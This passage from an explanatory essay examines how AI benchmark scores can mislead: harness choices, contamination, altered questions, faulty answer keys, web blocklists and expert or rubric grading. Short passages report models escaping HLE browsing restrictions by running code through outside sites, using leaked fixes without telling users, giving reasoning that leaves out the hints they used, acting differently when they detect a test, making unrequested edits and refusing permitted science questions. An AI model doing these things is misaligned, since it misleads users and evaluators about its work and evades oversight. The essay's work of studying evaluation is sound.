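OpenAI rounds the first figure to 98%. The percentages suggest that the set has about 41 problems, in which case GPT-6 Astra missed one. FrontierMath still separates the other three models, but it can't measure how much a later model improves on GPT-6 Astra.

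A saturated test can still show whether an update has damaged an old ability, but it is of little use for comparing how well leading models reason.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software around the model in a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built the test from unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the test.

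OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 99.9%, while some other reports give 62.7%. Both figures are correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation ran the model on the same semi-private games with two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
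| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

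OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of deleting its beginning. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes for GPT-6 Astra. The adapter also made the model faster and, at its best setting, cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

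OpenAI argues that its settings match how ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, work. That makes the 99.9% score better evidence of what those products can do on such games. The ARC Prize Foundation defends the standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way. The foundation also thinks a truly general AI should manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. It now publishes both scores with labels.

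Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's announcement lists 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW, which had itself repeated the comparison, points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. With both models on that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

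Refusals can shift a score just as much. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked many science questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older Claude model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when they counted as failures. Customers who have not switched on the fallback to an older model will get results closer to the lower figure.

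### Right answers from faulty reasoning

An exact-match test gives a correct answer the same credit whether the model proved it or guessed it. For example, a model may try a few small cases of a mathematics problem, notice a pattern and report the number it predicts. That method can fail on other problems, even if it gives the right answer on this one. In the same way, a student who crosses out the sixes will correctly reduce 16/64 to 1/4 but wrongly turn 16/65 into 1/5.

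*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., March 2025) showed that some models do well in competitions that check only the final number but poorly when they have to write proofs. Human experts graded the models' full written solutions to the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%.

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. Models available to the public scored much lower, with the best earning about 31% from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions.

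A year after *Proof or Bluff?*, even an open model could earn about half the points on the USA math olympiad. Kimi K2.6 scored 51.19% on the 2026 contest, third of seven models, according to figures Doroshenko compiled for a newsletter. It scored 71.74% on MathArena's questions from recent research papers. The gap between those scores doesn't isolate the difficulty of writing proofs, because the problems also differ. Olympiad results are also imprecise, because solving one more of the six problems adds about 17 percentage points.

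Other researchers grade each step of a solution. For ProcessBench, released in December 2024, experts examined 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. Some solutions reached the right answer despite containing an error, and this happened more often on harder problems. Scoring only the final answer therefore overstates how often models reason correctly, especially on harder problems.

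A model's written steps may not show how it reached its answer, even when every step is correct. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. This may not matter in mathematics, since a proof is valid however the model found it, but it matters more when a user reads the explanation to decide whether to trust a recommendation.

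### Do exam scores predict performance on a job?

Across a wide range of models, those that score well on one test usually score well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared dozens of open models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in their scores. A test can therefore help a buyer rule out a weak model.

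Choosing among the leading models is harder. OpenAI's announcement gives six models' scores on GPQA Diamond and on three tests that are closer to practical work: Terminal-Bench 4.0 (completing tasks on a command line), DeepSWE (software engineering) and HealthBench Professional (replying in health conversations).

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
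| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.1% | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 55.8% | 67.4% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 52.6% | 73.7% | 56.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 44.5% | 69.9% | 60.9% |

The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. GPQA Diamond scores have a correlation of 0.65 with DeepSWE scores, −0.18 with Terminal-Bench scores and about zero with HealthBench Professional scores. Six models are far too few for a reliable estimate. The differences between their GPQA Diamond scores are also small and mostly noise, so the exam can't be used to rank them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, is second on GPQA Diamond but last on two of the three other tests.

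A harder exam doesn't necessarily solve the problem. HLE still separates leading models, but it can rank them differently from work-like tests. Of the four models for which OpenAI lists an HLE score, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest, 57.2% with tools, but it scored highest on all three work-like tests. The companies may have used different tools, which could explain part of its low HLE score. A hospital or law firm choosing between these models would learn more by testing them on a few hundred of its own past cases, provided someone there can say which answers were right.

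## Experiments that test the tests

A model can score well on a reasoning test because it reasons well or because it saw the answers during training, and the score looks the same either way. Researchers can often tell such explanations apart by changing one part of the test, keeping the rest fixed and seeing whether the scores change.

### New questions of the same kind

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in pages the model can look up. Public tests are the most exposed, because developers train on text collected from the web. Many developers delete documents that share long runs of words with a known test, but this can miss reworded copies.

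GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. By mid-2024, the best models scored above 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this was memory by comparing models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems made as similar to GSM8K as possible.

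For each new problem, an annotator looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote one that took the same number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. By the end of this stage, they had discarded about a third of the 2,108 drafts. They then removed more problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

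The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Two old models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both.

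Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized the questions. The relationship was moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, so memorization probably wasn't the only cause.

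A contaminated model may still be able to reason. Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k but solved more than half of its problems, none of which it could have seen. The developers of the leading models may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone. This inference is reasonable but rests on one family of models.

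GSM1k can't settle the question for current models because its problems are too easy for them and the researchers had committed to publishing the set by June 2025.

#### Fresh problems for current models

One alternative is to keep collecting new problems. Every month, the MathArena project takes questions from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers for a test called ArXivMath. On the 49 problems from June 2026, Anthropic reports 91.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without tools, compared with 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With so few problems, the gap between the first two could be due to chance.

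Mythos 5.1 may have seen even these problems before, because its training data runs to June 2026 and Anthropic could not rule out that it included some of the abstracts. ArXivMath also has no matched set of older problems, so it can measure whether a model solves recent research problems but not how much contamination has raised its scores on other tests. AA-Omniscience's comparison of public and private questions is closer to the GSM1k design, because the same process produced both sets.

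Developers can also check whether a model has memorized answers to the tests they already use. *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the capabilities chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic filtered out results that looked memorized and scored the model again. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, the model's gains held up however strict the filter was, though a filter like this can miss some memorized answers. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

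### Altered questions

A second kind of experiment keeps the problem and changes its details, since someone who understands a problem should be able to solve it whatever the numbers are. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could vary. It generated 50 versions of each, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

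They also made the problems longer. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. In a further test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | One irrelevant clause |
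|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

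#### Were the drops real?

The drops in the second column of scores are weaker evidence than they look. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell from 88.0% on the original questions to an average of 82.1% on 50 altered sets. The 88.0% comes from only 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of about 6 points, roughly the size of the drop. The researchers treated that figure as exact when they tested whether the altered scores differed from it, so their test counted only the uncertainty in the 82.1% average, which is about one point.

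Ivanova and colleagues argue for a statistical test that allows for error in both scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR Blogposts tutorial that uses Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper as its case study. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

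Other researchers later re-evaluated 20 open models with a method that accounts for differences between individual questions, and found a significant change in performance for only eight. They also noticed that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, so some of the errors may be arithmetic mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked two models, finding their addition nearly perfect with numbers of up to four digits.

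The paper also emphasizes the variation between sets. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points across 50 sets of 100 questions for a model with an 82% chance of getting each question right. The variation still shows that Phi-3.5-mini solved some problems with some numbers and failed them with others, because a model that always solved 82 of the templates and always failed the other 18 would have scored the same on every set.

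#### The irrelevant clause

The drops in the last column can't be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause did not generally help.

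Some of these errors may come from how the models interpreted the question. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a solver has some reason to try to use each one. Another problem asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Two of OpenAI's models left out the donated items and answered $39, which seems to me a defensible reading of an odd question, and easier to defend than the kiwi answer.

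#### Reasoning models

The paper's results already differed between types of model. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored almost as well on questions with two more clauses as on the original questions, while the small open models' scores fell by about half. But o1-preview's score fell by nearly 20 points when the questions included the irrelevant clause.

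The claim that language models can't reason has persisted even though newer models have replaced the ones it was based on. *GSM-Symbolic* was still widely cited in 2026, when *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested that year's leading models on its questions. The post's author had seen no follow-up work showing that the old findings no longer held, and hoped to correct the record.

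Newer models can still give inconsistent answers when a prompt changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* found this with near-identical prompts, but most of those errors came from misreading images rather than faulty arithmetic.

### Altered prompts and settings

Evaluators can also keep the questions the same and change how they ask them. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changes to a prompt's layout, such as spacing and capital letters, could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on a task by as much as 76 points. In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues changed the order of the answer choices in multiple-choice tests and the way software selected the model's answer. These changes moved some models by as many as eight places in the ranking.

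These figures come from the worst cases on older models, so they don't reliably show how far a current model's score would move. Wording can still matter a lot when the test measures a behaviour instead of an ability, as with the one-line instruction that made Moon's small models abstain far more often.

The answer format can also lower a model's score. The software that Zhang and colleagues used for GSM1k normally stopped a reply after 256 tokens. This cut some models off before they had finished reasoning, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000. The software also took the last number in a reply as the answer, and sometimes marked a correct reply wrong because of its format. For a sample of models, people extracted these answers by hand, and the main findings hardly changed. The researchers also tried different prompts and worked examples. Individual scores changed, but the same families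 of models kept doing worse on the new problems. A comparison between two sets of questions can therefore be less sensitive to the test setup than either score alone.

#### Reasoning effort

With current models, the evaluator's choice of reasoning effort can affect scores as much as the choice of model, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The difference is usually smaller between the top settings. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort.

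CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems modelled on small research projects, shows a similar pattern. According to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 32.9% at high effort, 35.7% at extra high and 35.4% at maximum, a range of about two problems. Changing the harness had a much larger effect. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), which splits a problem into parts and gives each to a separate agent, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the same test from 17.7% to 31.4%.

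Raising a model's effort setting can also lower its score. On FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software projects, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher settings its code was correct more often, but it also made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and FrontierCode counts any edit outside the task as a failure. Telling the model to be brief reduced these edits, but Anthropic reported the scores without that instruction. A customer who welcomed the extra comments would consider the higher-effort work better despite its lower score.

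### Corrected questions and answer keys

Suppose that 6 of a test's 100 questions have the wrong reference answer. A model that knows everything can then score only 94%. Errors can also put the wrong model first, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 94 sound questions | 92 | 90 |
| True answers on the 6 faulty ones | 6 | 2 |
| Answers matching the faulty key | 0 | 4 |
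| Score with the faulty key | 92% | 94% |
| Score with the corrected key | 98% | 92% |

Model B might match the faulty answer key because the test was in its training data, or because it repeats a common misconception that the key's writer also held. If the errors had affected both models equally, correcting them would have raised the scores without changing their order.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, had been a standard test for years before researchers checked it systematically. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 100 questions from each subject and published the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Some are simple copying mistakes, where the test gives a different answer letter from the source. The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects, and in virology they affected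 57% of the questions examined. A model's virology score might therefore be almost meaningless even if its overall score is nearly right.

Error rates like 6.5% are low compared with those found in audits of newer, harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath's second version came out in June 2026, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to 135 problems across all four tiers and the removal of 12 more. These problems made up 42% of the test, according to Backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, so the errors had mainly made scores too low.

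A question can also be faulty when its reference answer is right. Each CritPt challenge received more than 40 hours of expert review on average, according to Epoch AI. Even so, for its corrected version, CritPT-Corrected, Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%) because they were ambiguous, contained typos or left out information. A physicist who filled a gap in the original wording with a different but reasonable assumption would have got a different answer, and the grader would have marked it wrong.

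Scores on CritPT-Corrected aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard because Anthropic changed both the wording and the grading, which it gave to one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected version is internal, so outsiders can't check whether the new wording favours any particular model. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which problems to correct. If reviewers looked only at problems that Claude had failed, the corrections would help Claude more than competing models.

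Checking every question by hand is slow, and researchers rarely revise a benchmark after its release. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a way to find the most likely errors first. The researchers record which models answered each question correctly and look for questions that don't fit the overall pattern. If strong models keep missing a question that weak models get right, the reference answer may be wrong. A language model checks the questions first and is especially good at catching grading problems. People then review the questions that were flagged. The method can't find an error that misleads every model in the same way.

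### Tests with the answers within reach

A model that can search the web may find the test itself. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is public, and many websites discuss its questions. Anthropic therefore blocks more than 70 sites and pages when it runs HLE with search. The list includes the dataset's host and its mirrors, web archives, homework-help sites, and translation services that could display a blocked page under another address. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also published a blocklist for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online.

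Blocklists are never complete, because new copies and discussions keep appearing. Anthropic therefore also has a language model read every transcript for signs that the tested model took an answer from a page about HLE, and it marks confirmed cases as wrong. It also lets the tested model open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as search results. In earlier testing, a model that could open any address it made up got around the restrictions by running its own code through outside websites.

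With these safeguards, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on HLE with tools and 60.9% without. Some of the 4-point difference could still come from leaked answers that the reviewer missed. Two developers' scores with tools are hard to compare unless both publish their blocklists.

#### A leaked solution in the code

Answers can also leak inside a coding task. Anthropic built a test in which the model has to fix a software problem whose solution is already somewhere in the files. For example, an earlier version of the code may contain the fix, or the system may include a newer release of the same package. The model has no internet access. Anthropic then checks whether the model tells the user where its solution came from.

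Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Anthropic calculates this rate both for all runs and for only those in which the model found the answer, and doesn't specify which this figure is. Its rate was higher than those of Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the sample was too small for the differences to be statistically significant. Claude Opus 5 and two other models had higher rates than Mythos 5.1.

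Using an existing fix is often good engineering, and a user may be glad to have it. But if the model doesn't say that it used one, the user may think it worked out the solution itself and trust it with a problem that has no fix to copy. An evaluator could draw the same wrong conclusion from a passing score. Checking the final code can't show where the fix came from, so someone has to read the record of what the model did.

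Models also often detect that they are being tested, which may make them more careful or more honest than they would be in ordinary use. Test scores are therefore weaker evidence about those traits than about abilities such as physics, which detecting a test doesn't improve.

### Do benchmarks measure what they are named for?

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are new, its answer key is perfect and nothing has leaked. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychologists who wanted to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and a model's reasoning can't be observed directly either.

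Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each paper. Some of the results were:

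| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reused data from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the test was valid | 53.4% |

Even among papers that defined the ability, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because the experts' judgments varied. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

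Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first three, on test design, are that test makers should define the ability precisely, avoid testing other skills by accident, and choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. A test that demands a strict output format, as about a fifth of those reviewed did, partly measures whether a model can follow the format. Questions on the competition exam AIME are unrepresentative because contestants can't use calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it would do with awkward numbers.

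The other five are to acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors models make, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Test makers can prepare for contamination by keeping some questions private from the start. Error analysis is perhaps the least familiar of the five. If most failures on a reasoning test are misread instructions, the test needs changing, even if it ranks the models well.

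Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K and judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Its makers defined the task clearly and wrote new problems for it, but they kept no private questions and published no analysis of errors. Contamination has probably raised scores over time. The problems also combine reading comprehension with logic, so a wrong answer could reflect a failure in either. Bean and colleagues are more cautious about treating GSM8K scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general, though both sides in the argument over *GSM-Symbolic* have tended to use them that way.

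The review covers only papers from academic conferences. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not hold for many of the tests in today's system cards.

Researchers can also examine validity by comparing scores across tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 benchmarks. The second condition is harder to meet because, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found, language models' scores on tests of different abilities tend to rise and fall together. A model's lead on a reasoning test may therefore reflect general ability rather than particular skill at reasoning.

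## Professional tasks judged by experts and rubrics

Evaluators need experts to test a model on open-ended work such as a sales forecast, a legal memo or a reply to a worried patient. They use these experts in two main ways. In a blind comparison, experts see a model's work next to a professional's, without labels, and choose the better one. In rubric grading, experts write the scoring criteria in advance, and a separate grader, usually a language model, applies them.

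A blind comparison needs fresh judgments for every model, while evaluators can reuse a rubric. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and developers can train a model to satisfy it.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. The OpenAI researchers started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work.

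Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that a professional made. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 judgments per model.

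Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as better than or as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

The "wins or ties" rate is easy to misread because it counts a tie as a success. Suppose a model wins 35 out of 100 comparisons with professionals, ties 13 and loses 52. Its rate is 48%, which looks close to parity, but the professionals' rate is 65%. Counting each tie as half a win would give the model 41.5%.

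All the models in the experiment are now more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable. The results are still useful for understanding expert judgment.

#### How far the experts agreed

Two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracted the difference between the two experts' scores from 1. Two people who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 71% suggests that the judgments depended heavily on personal opinion. With nearly 2,000 judgments per model, much of this disagreement averages out, but any preference that most experts share still affects the result.

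One such preference may be for work that looks good. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, especially the layout. This removed stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from better content, since the prompt also asked for correct work, but a GDPval win rate does not measure accuracy alone.

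The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad each loss was. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% as unusable. Most often they found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of cases they disagreed with the first expert and thought the model's work was better.

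OpenAI has since used a similar design for health advice. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy, and found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs, in the model's replies. The announcement doesn't describe the panel as blind to who had written each reply.

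### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test that uses rubrics. The model has to write the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health. Most of the conversations are synthetic. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, a language model pipeline generated these from situations physicians had listed, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. Others came from people trying to make models fail.

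A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries then wrote a rubric for each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 unique criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

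Suppose a user writes that her father has had chest pain for an hour and asks whether an antacid would help. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike | +6 | No | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as breathlessness | +5 | No | Yes |
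| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see if the antacid works | −8 | No | No |
| **Score** | | 14/25 = 56% | 15/25 = 60% |

Reply B scores higher even though it omits the one thing that might save the father's life. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory, because strengths can make up for failures, and uses thresholds instead. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is stricter and gives zero to any reply that contains a safety-critical error.

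Two subsets of HealthBench have their own scores. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations, on which the leading models of 2025 scored below 32%. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviours such as emergency referrals.

#### When physicians disagree

Even with validated criteria, physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Most of them worked in pairs, judging the same reply on the same criterion without a third opinion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people giving that answer at random at the same rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than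 chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Because no physician judged the same case twice, it is impossible to tell from the data whether a difference of opinion was considered or momentary.

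Missing information had a clearer effect than medical uncertainty:

| Type of conversation | Cases in which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree on how to answer a question that medicine has not settled, but they find it harder to judge a reply when they don't know enough about the patient. Fuller scenarios might remove some of the disagreement, though most would remain, because missing information about the patient explained only about 3% of the variation.

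### HealthBench Professional and the noise ceiling

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* from Becker's Physician Leadership. Physicians wrote the conversations used in the test.

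OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends the new test over the old ones for measuring progress among leading models. These are its scores for three successive models, adjusted for length and including a later correction to Astra's figures:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
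| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Scores rose by almost 13 points on HealthBench Professional, but by less than 2 on the original test. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, a level above which differences in score reflect flaws and disputes in the grading more than the quality of the replies. Given the physicians' disagreements, that ceiling could plausibly be well below 100%. If other physicians would reject many of the criteria that models still miss, a better model won't necessarily score higher.

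Flat scores alone can't prove this, since the newer models might have improved more at helping clinicians than at helping patients. As further evidence, OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional were much better predictors of gains on other tests it had held back. Those tests are internal, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

### The length adjustment

A long reply has more chances to earn points than a short one because each positive criterion gives points for including something, such as a warning or a follow-up question. A model that mentions everything will meet more criteria, but a clinician in a hurry may find its reply less useful.

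OpenAI therefore adjusts its scores according to the length of the final reply:

adjusted score = score − r × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is in characters, and r is the number of points deducted for every 500 characters above 2,000. It is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with replies averaging 3,185 characters. The excess is 1,185 characters, or 2.37 steps of 500, so the deduction is 2.37 × 1.47 = 3.5 points and the adjusted score is 64.7. Replies under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate:

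| Test and model | Before | Average length | Adjustment | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | −3.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | +1.4 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | −1.7 | 57.0 |

On the original HealthBench, Terra, a less capable model, scores higher than the other model before the adjustment but lower after it.

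#### Training a model to a rubric

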